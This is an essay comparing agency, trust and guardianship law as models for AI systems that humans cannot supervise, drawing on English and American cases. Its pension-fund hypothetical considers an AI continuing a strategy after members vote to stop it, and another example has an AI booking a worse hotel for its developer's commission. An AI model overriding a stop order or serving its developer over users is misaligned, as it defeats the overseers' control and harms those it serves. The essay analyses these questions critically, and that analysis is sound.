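# Trusteeship and guardianship as alternatives to agency for AI that humans cannot monitor

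## Agents, trustees and guardians

Agents, trustees and guardians are all fiduciaries, people who hold power over another person's affairs and must use it loyally and carefully for that person. An agent acts for a principal, who can instruct and dismiss the agent. A trustee holds and manages property for beneficiaries, who usually cannot give the trustee orders. A guardian decides for a ward, someone who lacks the legal ability to decide for himself. Courts in England and the United States have worked with all three for centuries, because anyone who acts for another person can cheat that person or do the job badly.

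The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. Software companies sell "AI agents" that book travel, write code and spend money for a user. The name implies that a human gives instructions, watches what happens and steps in when something goes wrong. That description fits poorly when an AI acts faster than humans can follow, or for reasons they cannot understand. A trustee might be the better model, since beneficiaries often cannot supervise their trustee either, and the law has other ways to hold trustees to account. But an AI that no longer takes orders might also start acting as a guardian and treat the humans it serves as wards. How serious that risk is depends on details of agency, trusteeship and guardianship that everyday speech blurs.

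### The principal's right of control

The standard American definition of agency is in section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). A Restatement is a summary of case law by the Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it is not legislation. Agency is "the fiduciary relationship that arises when" one person, the principal, shows another, the agent, that she wants the agent to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, add that the agent can change the principal's legal position towards other people. This makes agency useful in business but also dangerous. If a baker sends an agent to buy flour and the agent, within her authority, signs for ten tonnes, the baker owes the miller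 for ten tonnes.

An interim instruction is an order that the principal gives after the agent has started work. The power to give one is central to agency. Jackson's *Public and Private Fiduciaries* quotes an observation by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, that this power survives even a promise not to use it. Suppose the baker agrees in writing to leave all the buying to her agent for a year, but in March tells the agent to buy no more rye. The baker has broken the contract and may owe damages, but the agent must still stop buying rye. The principal can likewise end the agency at any time, though she must pay for the breach if doing so breaks a contract.

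The principal's power to interrupt the agent is hard to remove because, according to DeMott, the agent can make the principal liable to third parties. The baker must pay for the rye whether she wanted it or not, and without this power she would keep incurring debts from decisions she could no longer influence. A second reason is that the agent carries out the principal's will. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries are substitutes who act in a person's best interests. The agent must interpret the principal's instructions as the agent reasonably believes she would wish at the moment of acting, using her earlier wishes only as evidence of her current ones. The principal must therefore still exist to have wishes, and an individual principal's death ends the agent's actual authority once the agent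 has notice of it.

The principal need not use her control. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal* instruction, a model text for judges to read to juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires only that the agent be subject to another's "control or right to control" over how she does the work, so a baker who never telephones is still a principal. Jackson notes, however, that a veto over the end product of someone's work does not by itself create an agency, because a principal is expected to be able to direct day-to-day matters.

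Without control there is no agency, even if someone acts for what they believe is another's benefit and the other has voted for it. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a California ballot measure that took away same-sex couples' right to marry wanted to defend it on appeal, after the state's elected officials had declined to. The sponsors argued that they were agents of the state, but the US Supreme Court disagreed. The voters had approved the measure, and the sponsors sincerely meant to serve it, but nobody could tell them which arguments to make or order them to stop. In the Court's words, which DeMott quotes, they "answer to no one".

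An agent still has some discretion. In Jackson's example, a man hired to mow a lawn may reasonably conclude that he has authority to buy petrol for the mower. An expert agent has much more discretion in practice, since she knows the facts and the principal does not. But the principal can always overrule her, and she has a duty to keep the principal informed so that this is possible.

### Trustees and guardians

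A trust has three roles, whereas agency has two. Under the definition in an international convention signed at The Hague, which the UK's *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* reproduces, a settlor places assets under a trustee's control, during life or on death, for the benefit of a beneficiary or for a specified purpose. The HCCH, the organisation behind the convention, says in its *Outline 1985 Trusts Convention* that the trustee is "charged with, and accountable for" running the trust. Lawyers have long treated trusts as part of property law. Langbein (1995) argued in *The Contractarian Basis of the Law of Trusts* that this view is incomplete, and that a trust is fundamentally a bargain between the settlor and the trustee about how to manage and distribute the assets. The beneficiary benefits from that bargain but is not a party to it.

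Suppose a grandmother leaves shares to a trustee to pay for her grandson's education until he turns twenty-five. At twenty-two he wants a motorcycle. He is an intelligent adult and the money is for his benefit, but he cannot order the trustee to sell shares to buy one, or dismiss her for refusing. The trustee must follow the terms his grandmother wrote, and within them she uses her own judgment without supervision. If she steals from the fund or ignores the terms, he can go to court.

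Trusts can also serve a group of people who want different things, which agency handles poorly. Jackson notes that a trustee can settle conflicts between beneficiaries when managing and distributing the property. A retired teacher may want safe bonds while a young firefighter in the same fund wants growth, and neither can order the trustee to favour him.

The roles of agent and trustee can overlap. In a revocable trust, the settlor keeps the power to change the terms or take the property back. In the Restatement, an "agent-trustee" is a trustee whom the settlor or one or more beneficiaries control. So a trustee may still have to take orders if the arrangement gives someone the power to issue them.

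A guardian's authority comes from the state, as Jackson notes in passing, whereas an agent's comes from the principal's voluntary choice. Usually, a court finds that an adult lacks capacity, the legal ability to make a particular decision, and appoints someone to make it for him. (Some US states call a guardian of property a conservator.) The ward need not have agreed and cannot dismiss the guardian on his own. A guardian's powers can also be much wider than a trustee's. A trustee controls only the trust property, but a court may let a guardian decide where the ward lives and which medical treatment he receives.

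| | Agent | Trustee | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the relation | Principal and agent, by mutual assent | Settlor, by placing property in trust on stated terms | A court, under powers from the state |
| Who can give orders | The principal, at any time | Usually nobody day to day; the terms bind, and may reserve powers to someone | The court; the ward usually cannot |
| Who can end it | Either side, at any time | The settlor if the trust is revocable; otherwise it ends under its terms or by law, and a court can remove the trustee | The court; the ward's death also ends it |
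| Whose wishes or interests count | The principal's present wishes | The beneficiaries' interests, as the settlor's terms define them | The ward's interests and wishes, in proportions that vary from place to place |
| Who checks the representative | The principal, with the courts behind her | Beneficiaries or another enforcer, through the courts | The court |

The represented person has less say under trusteeship than under agency, and less still under guardianship, but for different reasons. The grandson cannot give orders because of the trust terms his grandmother wrote, while the ward cannot because a judge found him unfit to do so. Inferring that a person is unfit to give orders because he has no right to give them confuses trusteeship with guardianship.

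### Four ways of being unable to supervise

When people say that nobody could supervise a representative, they may mean one of several things. An owner who lives abroad cannot observe what the manager letting out her flat does. A patient cannot understand whether her surgeon chose the right technique, even if she watches a film of the operation. A client whose trader has two seconds to close a position cannot direct the trade in time, though she may understand it when she reads the statement that evening. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to decide at all, because he cannot weigh the facts even when someone explains them slowly and in plain words.

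The law treats these inabilities differently. The absent owner remains a principal and can dismiss her manager even from abroad. He must keep her informed, and he may not take secret profits or use her property for himself. Distance weakens her control in practice, but the remedy is to give her the information she needs to instruct him.

More information of that kind would not help the patient much. Her protection comes partly from the requirement of consent. The surgeon must explain the serious risks and the alternatives in terms she can follow, and she may refuse. The rest comes from other surgeons, who can tell a court whether the work was competent. The surgeon is not normally her agent (DeMott and Tan warn that many people who provide services to others are not agents in the legal sense), but agency law has a similar rule. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal,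 such as an agent's buying the principal's property for herself. The consent counts only if it concerns a specific act or a foreseeable type of act and the agent discloses the material facts. Both rules assume that an expert can explain the decision in terms a layperson understands. Someone who knows nothing about suturing can still grasp that one patient in fifty loses some hearing. If no honest explanation of that kind is possible, neither rule offers much protection.

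Because trades happen too fast for the client to approve each one, she gives the trader authority in advance. She might tell him to keep at least half the money in bonds and never to borrow, and let him act alone within those limits. DeMott describes this kind of consent as staying in the background while the agent deals with others, so it binds the principal to a bargain even if she would by then prefer to escape it. The client gives up control over individual trades but keeps control over the trader, since she can tell him to stop before the next one.

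None of these works for the man with dementia. Reports and explanations do not help him, and he can no longer set limits in advance. He also cannot appoint an agent now because, as Jackson writes, a principal must have the legal capacity to direct the agent throughout the relationship. Many legal systems soften this rule by letting people sign, while still able, a power of attorney that survives a later loss of capacity. Without such an arrangement, someone else has to decide for him, and courts appoint guardians to do so.

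Only the last of the four inabilities justifies taking the decision away from the person. The other three call for reporting, explanation, outside experts or limits fixed beforehand, all of which let the person decide whether the work continues. A trust does not depend on any of the four, since a settlor can create one for a newborn child or for an accountant who could run the portfolio better than the trustee. Trusts are relevant to AI partly because they show that a representative can be free of day-to-day orders without anyone declaring the people she serves incompetent.

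### Borrowing from law without applying it

None of these rules makes an AI anyone's agent in law. Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, software can be neither principal nor agent, and programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, traces this to a requirement that both parties to an agency be persons, meaning individuals, organisations or other entities that can hold rights and owe duties. The comment excludes programs from this category, along with animals and inanimate objects. Powell argues that the law should change because the drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and systems that can cope with unexpected conditions deserve different treatment.

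Legal scholars disagree about whether AI systems should count as agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) reports an apparent consensus that they cannot be agents under current common law, then lists scholars who reject the Restatement's position and others who support it. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency stops being useful exactly where an AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. His concern is liability. A principal is not generally liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so calling a runaway program an "agent" could free its user from liability and leave the responsibility with a machine.

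Old legal relations can help settle how an AI should behave and who should oversee it, whatever courts decide about personhood. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems of information, authority and loyalty, but doubts that ordinary monitoring will keep up with AI. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They oppose applying it directly because engineers can restrict software in ways nobody can restrict an employee. For example, engineers can build the interfaces between a program and other systems so that certain actions are unavailable. Desai and Riedl also found that computer science's theory of agents lacked duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and they want to add them.

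Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes law as a "coach" for AI, a store of worked-out answers from which a system can learn. He wants it to help with, among other problems, what he calls orientation, or which humans an AI should look to for its objectives and values. In his example, an AI assistant booking a hotel should serve the traveller and not pick a worse room that earns its developer a higher commission. Agency law offers good guidance in this case because the traveller is one person with one trip to plan, and he can reject the assistant's choice.

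Human fiduciaries fear lawsuits and disgrace, but Kolt finds it unclear how financial penalties or social sanctions would work on an AI. The division of powers is easier to apply to AI: who may give instructions, who may stop the work, who may inspect the records, and whose view prevails when they disagree.

### The pension fund vote

Suppose an AI manages a pension fund for a town's current and retired employees. It invests their money under a strategy that none of them can understand. The auditor can confirm that the assets exist but cannot tell whether the strategy is sound, and neither can the town's officials. The members grow uneasy, vote, and tell the AI to stop. The AI calculates that stopping will leave them poorer.

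The AI should plainly serve the members, which answers Boeglin's question of orientation. It is harder to decide whether the AI should treat their vote as a principal's order, a beneficiary's complaint or a ward's wish.

If the vote is an order, the AI may warn the members about the consequences of stopping, but it must then stop. The members don't have to give it reasons. If the vote is a complaint, the AI must take it seriously and answer it, but may continue if the fund's terms allow. Members who are still unhappy must go to a court or whoever else enforces those terms. If the vote is a ward's wish, the AI weighs it against other considerations and decides for itself what would be good for the members.

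Each reading has a problem. Jackson doubts that a large group can act as a principal at all, and her historical example supports that doubt. Several English colonies in seventeenth-century North America let each freeman instruct a delegate to vote on his behalf. The freemen so often revoked their proxies, gave them to someone else or turned up in person that counting the votes became nearly impossible, and the colonies gave up the practice by the end of the century. A few thousand pension members could not run a portfolio that way. But an instruction to stop is much simpler than an investment policy, and a yes-or-no vote conveys it quite well, although it is a poor way to decide what to do with the money afterwards. If the members can only stop the AI, they hold something like a veto, which is too little for agency in the strict sense. The AI could still have to obey the vote if the town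 wrote a power to halt the strategy into the fund's terms, much as a trustee is bound by the terms of a trust.

Treating the members as wards seems to fit the facts least well. They know what they are voting on, and they know that nobody they trust can check the strategy, which is a good reason for wanting to leave it. They cannot understand the strategy or direct it trade by trade, but that does not show that they need a guardian, any more than a patient's refusal of an operation she does not understand shows that she needs one.

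That leaves the members as beneficiaries, as they would usually be if humans ran the fund. But when a human trustee overrides a complaint, auditors, lawyers and judges can follow her reasons and overrule her, whereas nobody in this town can follow the AI's reasons.

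## What a trustee decides and whose wishes bind the trustee

A principal can correct her agent while the work goes on, but a settlor usually cannot correct her trustee, because she has died or has given up the power to interfere. She must therefore give most of her instructions at the start, in the trust instrument, the document that sets up the trust. Some of its terms leave the trustee no choice, while others state a purpose or give the trustee a discretion, a power to choose within limits.

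Suppose the grandmother who left shares for her grandson's education told the trustee to pay his university fees, plus whatever the trustee thinks reasonable for living costs while he studies. The trustee must pay the fees but can decide how much to give him for living costs. If he asks for £900 a month, the trustee can look at local rents and pay £700, so the grandmother never had to guess the figure. The trust's purpose, his education, helps the trustee decide on requests the grandmother did not foresee. A motorcycle falls outside that purpose, unless perhaps he needs it to reach a placement at a hospital that no bus serves.

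As Jackson describes American trust law, a trustee follows the trust's terms first and turns to the beneficiaries' interests only where those terms are vague or ambiguous, or leave the choice to her. Many settlors, the people who create trusts, also narrow that choice by tying payments to a standard such as the beneficiary's health, education or support, so that a court can judge the trustee's decision against it.

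### The duties that stand in for supervision

A trustee's strictest duty is to follow the terms of the trust. A trustee who exceeds her powers can be liable for the loss even if a good lawyer told her she was acting within them. In *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, a UK Supreme Court judgment usually called *Pitt v Holt*, Lord Walker (2013) gave the example of trustees who relied on legal advice and sold leaseholds they had no power to sell.

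The duty of loyalty is nearly as strict. Brown's *AI and trusteeship*, an article from Swansea University's law school on trustees' duties in English law, retells the leading case, *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease. The judge admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind" who could not take it.

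The duty of prudence leaves a trustee more room for judgment. Victorian judges asked whether the trustee had taken the precautions an ordinary prudent man of business would take in his own affairs. The Trustee Act 2000 now requires reasonable care and skill, and expects more of anyone with special knowledge, so a bank acting as trustee owes a higher standard of care than a relative with no financial expertise. On the same principle, an AI trustee that analysed markets better than any banker would be held to a higher standard than a banker, though it is unclear who could tell whether it had met that standard.

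A trustee with several beneficiaries must also be impartial. In one of Brown's cases, trustees held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. The owner's widow was entitled to 46/80 of them and five other people to the rest. When she died, her heir asked the trustees for his portion in shares. That would have given him about 57 per cent of the company, and a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority one. He would have received more than 46/80 of the value, so the trustees had to sell the shares on the open market instead.

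The trustee must also exercise her discretion herself. She may hire agents for many tasks, including managing investments, but in Walker's words it is "for advisers to advise and for trustees to decide". He accepted that this is difficult when lay trustees must digest technical advice, for instance about a pension fund surplus. She may not simply obey the settlor either. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), a farmer chose family friends as trustees, and they signed whatever he put in front of them because reading it would have felt like prying. They were failing as trustees, although the same obedience might have made them model agents. Walker held that the settlor's wishes are always relevant, but that a trustee who lets them displace all her own judgment leaves her decisions open to serious question.

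### How little courts interfere

Courts will usually let a trustee's decision stand, even if it is a bad one, as long as the trustee stayed within the terms of the trust, acted honestly and considered what was relevant. In *Gisborne v Gisborne* (1877), Lord Cairns said that when trustees have discretion and are willing to use it, the court does not normally comment on whether they used it wisely.

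An honest trustee must do more than avoid stealing. Lord Westbury held in *The Duke Of Portland And Others v Lady Mary E Topham* (1864) that whoever uses a power must have "an entire and single view to the real purpose" of that power. Suppose the grandson's trustee pays him generous living costs because he has promised to lend her half. The payments are within the terms of the trust, but they are improper because she makes them to benefit herself. An AI managing a pension fund could go wrong in a similar way if it kept within every written limit but favoured companies that buy its developer's services.

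*Pitt v Holt* sets out what a court does when trustees were honest but careless or badly advised. The UK Supreme Court heard two appeals together. In one, Mark Futter and his fellow trustee paid out money from two family trusts on their solicitors' advice. They and the solicitors had overlooked a provision of tax law, and Futter received a large tax bill. In the other, Derek Pitt had received £1.2 million in damages for serious head injuries from a road accident. Financial advisers recommended putting the money in a trust, but their report did not mention inheritance tax, which a differently drafted trust would have avoided. In both cases, representatives asked the court to undo the transactions because those responsible had failed to consider something relevant.

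The court refused both requests on that ground. It held that a judge can intervene only if the failure to consider something was serious enough to be a breach of duty, apart from exceptional cases such as deadlock between honest trustees. People who follow apparently competent advice do not breach their duty merely because the advice was wrong. The court set the Pitts' trust aside on a different ground, because Mrs Pitt had acted on a grave mistake about its tax effects, but the Futters remained liable for their tax.

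Robert Ham, the barrister who argued the losing side of the point about duty, still thinks the decision was misconceived, as he writes in *The rule in Hastings-Bass after Pitt v Holt and Futter v Futter*. He had argued in court that requiring a breach of duty produces arbitrary results, since the outcome may depend on whether the adviser who made the error was also a trustee. He has a point about the beneficiaries, who suffer equally either way. But without the requirement, trustees could ask a court to reverse any decision that turned out badly, and nobody who dealt with them could rely on what they did.

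Courts also tend to hand a decision back to the trustee when they find fault with it. Walker discussed a car worker named Kerr, who had angina and claimed a disability pension from British Leyland's scheme. The trustee company rejected the claim without being properly informed. The Court of Appeal cancelled the rejection but would not declare Kerr entitled to the pension, and told the trustee to reconsider the claim. According to the UKSC Blog's *Case comment Lehtimäki and ors v Cooper*, the Supreme Court restated the "non-intervention principle" in 2020 but made an exception, telling Dr Lehtimäki, a member of a charity, how to vote even though he had done nothing wrong. WTLR's *Lehtimäki & ors v Cooper* (2020) adds that courts may recognise further exceptions.

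This restraint depends on the court being able to find out how the trustee decided. Warner J, an earlier judge whom Walker quotes, asked what the trustees had a duty to consider, whether they failed to consider it, and what they would have done if they had considered it. English trustees need not volunteer their reasons to beneficiaries, but in *Pitt v Holt* the judges could read the advisers' report and see that it omitted inheritance tax. The records of the town's pension AI might list every document it had read without showing how any of them affected its choice. If so, a court that declined to intervene would be trusting a process it could not examine, and the AI's good reputation would not be enough to justify that trust.

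### Would a machine fail at these duties?

Brown concludes that software should only ever assist a trustee. It may keep accounts, work out shares among a large class of beneficiaries and search for investments, but humans should make every discretionary decision. He is answering scholars such as Anselmo Reyes, who thinks AI could become an "acceptable trustee" with human "protectors" to assist it.

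Several of Brown's objections concern the AI tools of 2025, which invent facts. They may also chase short-term growth and build a dangerously concentrated portfolio, or recommend a company without noticing that the trustee owns shares in it. Brown also cites *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), under which trustees must get the best price for trust property but may sometimes refuse the highest bid. He thinks AI cannot see when the highest bidder is short of money or a risk to the trust's reputation. This is hard to accept as a permanent limit, because a system that can read a bidder's accounts can discount his offer if he is short of money. Brown puts the Torquay shares beyond AI's "current capabilities" too, but the issue there was the extra value of a controlling stake, which any competent valuer knows about.

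Brown mentions opacity alongside invented facts. Better engineering should reduce how often an AI invents facts, but opacity could get worse, because a more capable AI may be harder for humans to follow.

Other objections rest on current law. An AI is not a legal person, so a trustee cannot delegate a discretion to it. Its investment recommendations do not count as the "advice" that the Trustee Act requires, because an adviser needs a licence. Parliament could change both rules, and neither helps much in deciding how an AI should behave once people depend on it.

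Only the argument about conscience would hold for any machine. Brown writes that trust law is steeped in human conscience "no matter how advanced AI becomes", and he treats the market lease as an example of loyalty's moral character. The lease is an odd example because the trustee would have lost his profits even if he had done everything possible for the child, so the result did not depend on his conscience. A flat ban on profiting is also one of the easier rules to impose on software with no bank account, although the ban would have to cover the developer too.

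Companies have no conscience of their own either, yet English law lets them be trustees. The comparison with AI is limited, because Walker expects a corporate trustee's "responsible officers and staff" to exercise the judgment. If conscience means deciding as a conscientious person would, people can test a machine for it, at least on cases they understand. Better decisions would not give a machine a conscience, though, if the word means being able to feel guilt and deserve blame. Brown's conclusion depends on this second meaning, although his cases mostly support the first.

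### The settlor's priority

Loyalty, prudence and impartiality protect a beneficiary against the trustee much more than against the settlor. Jackson argues that modern private trust law exists mainly to carry out the settlor's wishes and leaves only "crumbs" for the beneficiary. A settlor can waive many of the trustee's duties and excuse her in advance from liability, though not for bad faith or intentional misconduct, according to a Delaware case that Jackson cites. The settlor's terms can also limit the duty of impartiality. If the grandmother's terms favour one grandchild, the trustee must favour him too. The Utah Code's *Uniform Trust Code* (2025) supports this reading, since it defines the "interests of the beneficiaries" as the interests that the terms of the trust provide.

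According to Jackson, being consulted does not give a beneficiary much influence either. A trustee instructed to keep someone in comfort has to find out how comfortable he is, but she treats his answer as evidence of whether she is meeting the settlor's standard. Jackson observes that rich founders of poorhouses did not ask the poor what they needed.

A trustee's discretion has limits. Walker describes *Klug v Klug* (1918), in which a mother who was one of two trustees blocked a payment to her daughter because she disliked the daughter's husband. The court overrode her because she had not asked herself whether the payment would be good for her daughter. Brown reports that a settlor cannot remove the trustee's duty to keep accounts and show them to beneficiaries. Ethan Leib and David Ponet, whom Jackson cites, think that a trustee who takes beneficiaries' best interests seriously must seek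 their views.

These rules matter a lot to someone with a bad trustee. They don't refute Jackson, because each can be read as making the trustee do what the settlor wanted. The mother in *Klug*, for example, had ignored the purpose of her power. A better test is a case in which the settlor and the beneficiary want different things and the trustee is behaving properly.

### When the settlor keeps control

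In a revocable trust, the settlor's wishes prevail. The rule appears in section 603 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that American states adopt with their own changes. Under the Utah Code's *Settlor's powers* (2025), the trustee may follow the settlor's direction even when it contradicts the trust's terms. As long as the settlor can revoke the trust and has the capacity to do so, the trustee owes duties "exclusively" to the settlor. McCouch (2018) explains that the Code's policy is to treat a revocable trust as the functional equivalent of a will. People named in a will have no claim on the money while the person who made it is alive. If the grandmother had made her trust revocable, she could have told the trustee to buy the motorcycle or to cancel the trust.

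States differ about what happens if she then develops dementia. Utah's condition is no longer met, so the grandson's rights are no longer subject to her control. PocketLaw's *Trustee's duties; powers of withdrawal* reproduces Pennsylvania's version, under which the trustee still owes the duties to the settlor "regardless of" her legal capacity, and the Maine Revised Statutes have had no capacity condition since a 2019 amendment. Read literally, those two statutes make the trustee answerable only to her, even if she can no longer understand the trust's accounts. McCouch argues that courts have been more flexible than such wording suggests, and have let beneficiaries sue over breaches that the settlor did not know about or approve.

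After the settlor signs an irrevocable trust, she has no further role, but what she wrote continues to bind the trustee. She cannot change the terms about the motorcycle, and whether the grandson can change them depends on where he lives.

### Ending a trust early

Richard Wright left his East India stock to trustees, who were to reinvest the dividends until his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier, turned twenty-five, and then give him everything. Vautier turned twenty-one in March 1841 and asked for the stock at once, because he was about to marry and wanted to set himself up in business. The other heirs replied that it was not his until he was twenty-five. In *Saunders v. Vautier*, the Lord Chancellor let Vautier have the stock four years early. He held that it already belonged to Vautier, because Wright had separated it from the rest of his estate for Vautier's benefit and named nobody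 to take it if Vautier died young.

The case led to a wider rule in English law. *Saunders v Vautier*, a digest of the decision, states that beneficiaries can end a trust and tell the trustees where to send the property if they all agree, are legally competent adults, and together own the whole benefit of the trust.

Beneficiaries who can end a trust by agreement cannot use the same agreement to run it. In *In Re Brockbank* (1948), all the beneficiaries were competent adults and wanted the remaining trustee to appoint their candidate as a new trustee. He chose someone else, and the court would not interfere. A later statute softened the rule about appointments, but it is still a little strange that beneficiaries can generally take the property away from a trustee whom they may not instruct.

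A Massachusetts court took the opposite view in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889). Wilbur Claflin left his son Adelbert a third of his personal estate, to be paid as $10,000 at twenty-one, another $10,000 at twenty-five, and the balance at thirty. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the rest before he was twenty-five. He lost, although nobody else had any interest in the money and the judge, Field, accepted that the English cases favoured him. Field reasoned that a man may give away his own property with whatever lawful restrictions he likes, and that this restriction was not useless, because Adelbert was less likely to spend the fund while the trustees held it. The US Supreme Court approved the decision in 1913. *Trust Modification*, an ACTEC Foundation guide for lawyers, explains that the Uniform Trust Code adopts the decision's principles.

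Both rules apply to the grandson. Suppose his grandmother's will gives him whatever remains when he turns twenty-five, and no one else is entitled to anything. He is twenty-two, has finished his degree, and £90,000 is left. In England he can end the trust now and take all the money, but while the trust continues he cannot order the trustee to sell a few shares and buy him a motorcycle.

In Illinois he would probably have to wait. Under the Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, the beneficiaries can end the trust only if a court finds that no material purpose still requires it, and keeping £90,000 from a twenty-two-year-old looks very much like one. Under section 15403 of the California Probate Code, a court may decide that his reason for wanting the money outweighs the grandmother's purpose, so a plan to buy a dental practice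 might succeed where a plan to buy a motorcycle failed. The court cannot make that decision if she validly restricted his power to transfer his interest.

If the grandmother had created the trust during her life and were still alive, she could help him. The section of the same name in the Vermont Statutes lets the settlor and all the beneficiaries together end a trust, even when that conflicts with its material purpose. So American law defers to the settlor even when she regrets the terms she set.

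Under English law, the grandson cannot end the trust alone if it has a second beneficiary, such as a cousin who receives the money if he dies before twenty-five. He needs the cousin's agreement. If she is nine years old, she cannot give it, and he must wait unless a court consents on her behalf.

So Jackson's description fits the American rule better than the English one. In England, an adult can override the grandmother's wish to protect him from his own spending if he owns the whole benefit, or shares it with people who are all able to agree.

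### Who would write an AI's terms?

If the town's pension AI were a trustee, its developer should not have a settlor's priority, even though the developer trains the system and is the obvious candidate to write the trust's terms. Field deferred to Wilbur Claflin because the money had been Claflin's to give, whereas the pension members earned theirs. Likewise, a person who lets an AI manage her savings is not receiving a gift from the company that built it. If the developer's wishes ranked first, Langbein's bargain between settlor and trustee would be between a firm and its own product, and an AI that booked Boeglin's traveller into a worse hotel to earn the developer a commission could be a faithful trustee.

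A legislature has a better claim to the role of settlor. Jackson, who prefers corporate law as a model for public office, still sees some use for trust law where Congress creates an agency by statute. Like a settlor, Congress writes down the purpose and is not available to answer daily questions. Unlike a dead settlor, it can amend what it wrote, and voters can replace its members. She worries about terms as broad as "the public interest". English judges have used the idea that officials are trustees to strike down cheaper London fares and free bus travel for pensioners, which were matters for voters. An AI told to serve the public's best interests could likewise settle political disputes through how it interprets that instruction.

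A user who writes the terms for her own affairs is both settlor and beneficiary. This arrangement most resembles a revocable trust, and the AI's position is close to an agent's because she can change the terms whenever she likes. Thousands of users cannot change the terms so easily. Jackson doubts that "the people" can be a settlor, for much the same reasons she doubts they can be a principal.

The terms might also outlast everyone who wrote them. Jackson describes the objection that treating America's Founders as settlors would let their preferences govern people who never agreed to them. An AI's mandate could put a later generation in Adelbert Claflin's position, but without a fixed end to the wait, which for him came at age thirty. Private trust law traditionally limited this kind of control through the rule against perpetuities, which restricted how far into the future a settlor could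 postpone ownership, by reference to the lifetimes of people already alive when the trust began.

Neither *Saunders* nor *Claflin* would help the pension members much. The American rule in *Claflin* protects the trust's original purpose, and the English rule in *Saunders* requires every beneficiary to be a competent adult and to agree. One minor drawing a dead employee's pension could make that impossible, as could one retiree who refuses. A majority could stop the AI only if the trust's terms allowed it from the start, and a developer that profits while the AI keeps running has little reason to include such a term.

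## Who holds a trustee to account when the beneficiary cannot

Many beneficiaries can supervise a trustee no better than the pension members can supervise their AI. Trusts serve infants, people with dementia and grandchildren not yet born, none of whom can read accounts or hire a lawyer. Trust law assigns other people to watch the trustee and penalizes misconduct they discover. The law still depends on monitoring, because a penalty deters only a trustee who thinks she might be caught.

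### Judging the trustee afterwards

Economists use "agency" more broadly than lawyers do. To economists, an agency problem arises whenever one person depends on another's decisions and cannot fully observe them, so a trustee can present an agency problem without legally being anyone's agent. Agency costs are the losses that result when the two people's interests diverge.

A company has one main agency problem, between its shareholders and its managers. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, pointed out that a trust has two, because the trustee may neglect what the settlor wanted or what the beneficiaries want. He thinks the law should reduce both problems, but only as far as the settlor's instructions allow. Under the traditional rule, the settlor cannot sue to enforce the trust, even while she is alive. The beneficiaries have to do it, and their interests only partly match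 hers. If a woman sets up a trust to pay her grandson's tuition, he would sue a trustee who stole the money, but not one who broke the terms by buying him a motorcycle.

*An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) explains why it is hard to control trustees more tightly in advance. Nobody can write instructions for every situation, and a trustee without discretion cannot use the expertise the settlor chose her for. Constant monitoring often fails because people who hire an expert for a skill they lack cannot check the work. Results are poor evidence of effort, since a house may stay unsold because the broker was lazy, the owner asked too much or the market fell. Commission helps only a little. A broker on 5 per cent earns $50 by raising the price $1,000, so she will not do $100 of extra work to achieve it.

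Fiduciary law lets the trustee act first and a court review her conduct later. The duties of loyalty and care are broad so that the court can ask what the parties would have agreed if they had foreseen the situation. Suppose the trustee lends the grandson's fund to her own struggling company. The grandmother's will may not mention loans, but a judge can easily work out that she would have forbidden this one. Sitkoff describes deterrence as the "functional core" of fiduciary duty beneath its moralising language.

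If he is right, Brown's worry that a machine has no conscience matters less, because the system only needs the trustee to want to avoid paying. But someone must still find out what the trustee did, recognise it as wrong and have the right to sue.

### What a trustee must reveal

Section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code requires a trustee to keep the main beneficiaries informed of the facts they need to protect their interests. The trustee must answer reasonable requests for information and report at least once a year to those who are entitled to a report or ask for one. The report covers the trust's property, debts, income and spending, the trustee's pay and, where feasible, the market value of the assets.

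A report can also protect the trustee. Under section 1005, a beneficiary generally has one year to sue after receiving a report that adequately discloses a possible claim. This deadline is fair to a trustee who explains an awkward transaction plainly, but it would be much less fair if it started when an AI sent the pension members forty thousand pages of accurate trading records. A court could reasonably hold that disclosure nobody can understand is not adequate, but it would need an expert to explain what a reader could have understood.

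English law imposes some duties on trustees that no settlor can remove, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Armitage v Nurse* (1997). Paula Armitage complained that her trustees had mismanaged farmland held for her. The trust's terms excused them from liability for any loss not caused by their own "actual fraud", and Lord Justice Millett upheld that clause, even for gross negligence. But he also said that trustees owe beneficiaries an "irreducible core of obligations" that the beneficiaries can enforce, and that without it there is no trust. The core includes the duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries' benefit, but not duties of skill, care or prudence.

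This minimum is low for a human trustee and hard to apply to an AI. A trustee is dishonest in Millett's sense if she knows that what she is doing is against the beneficiaries' interests, or does not care whether it is. A court can infer a human trustee's dishonesty from letters, lies under questioning and money in the wrong account. If a developer copied the Armitage clause into an AI's terms, the pension members would have to prove what the AI knew or was indifferent to. They could recover nothing if the AI honestly pursued a bad strategy, which is the more likely failure.

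### Repayment, lost profits and removal

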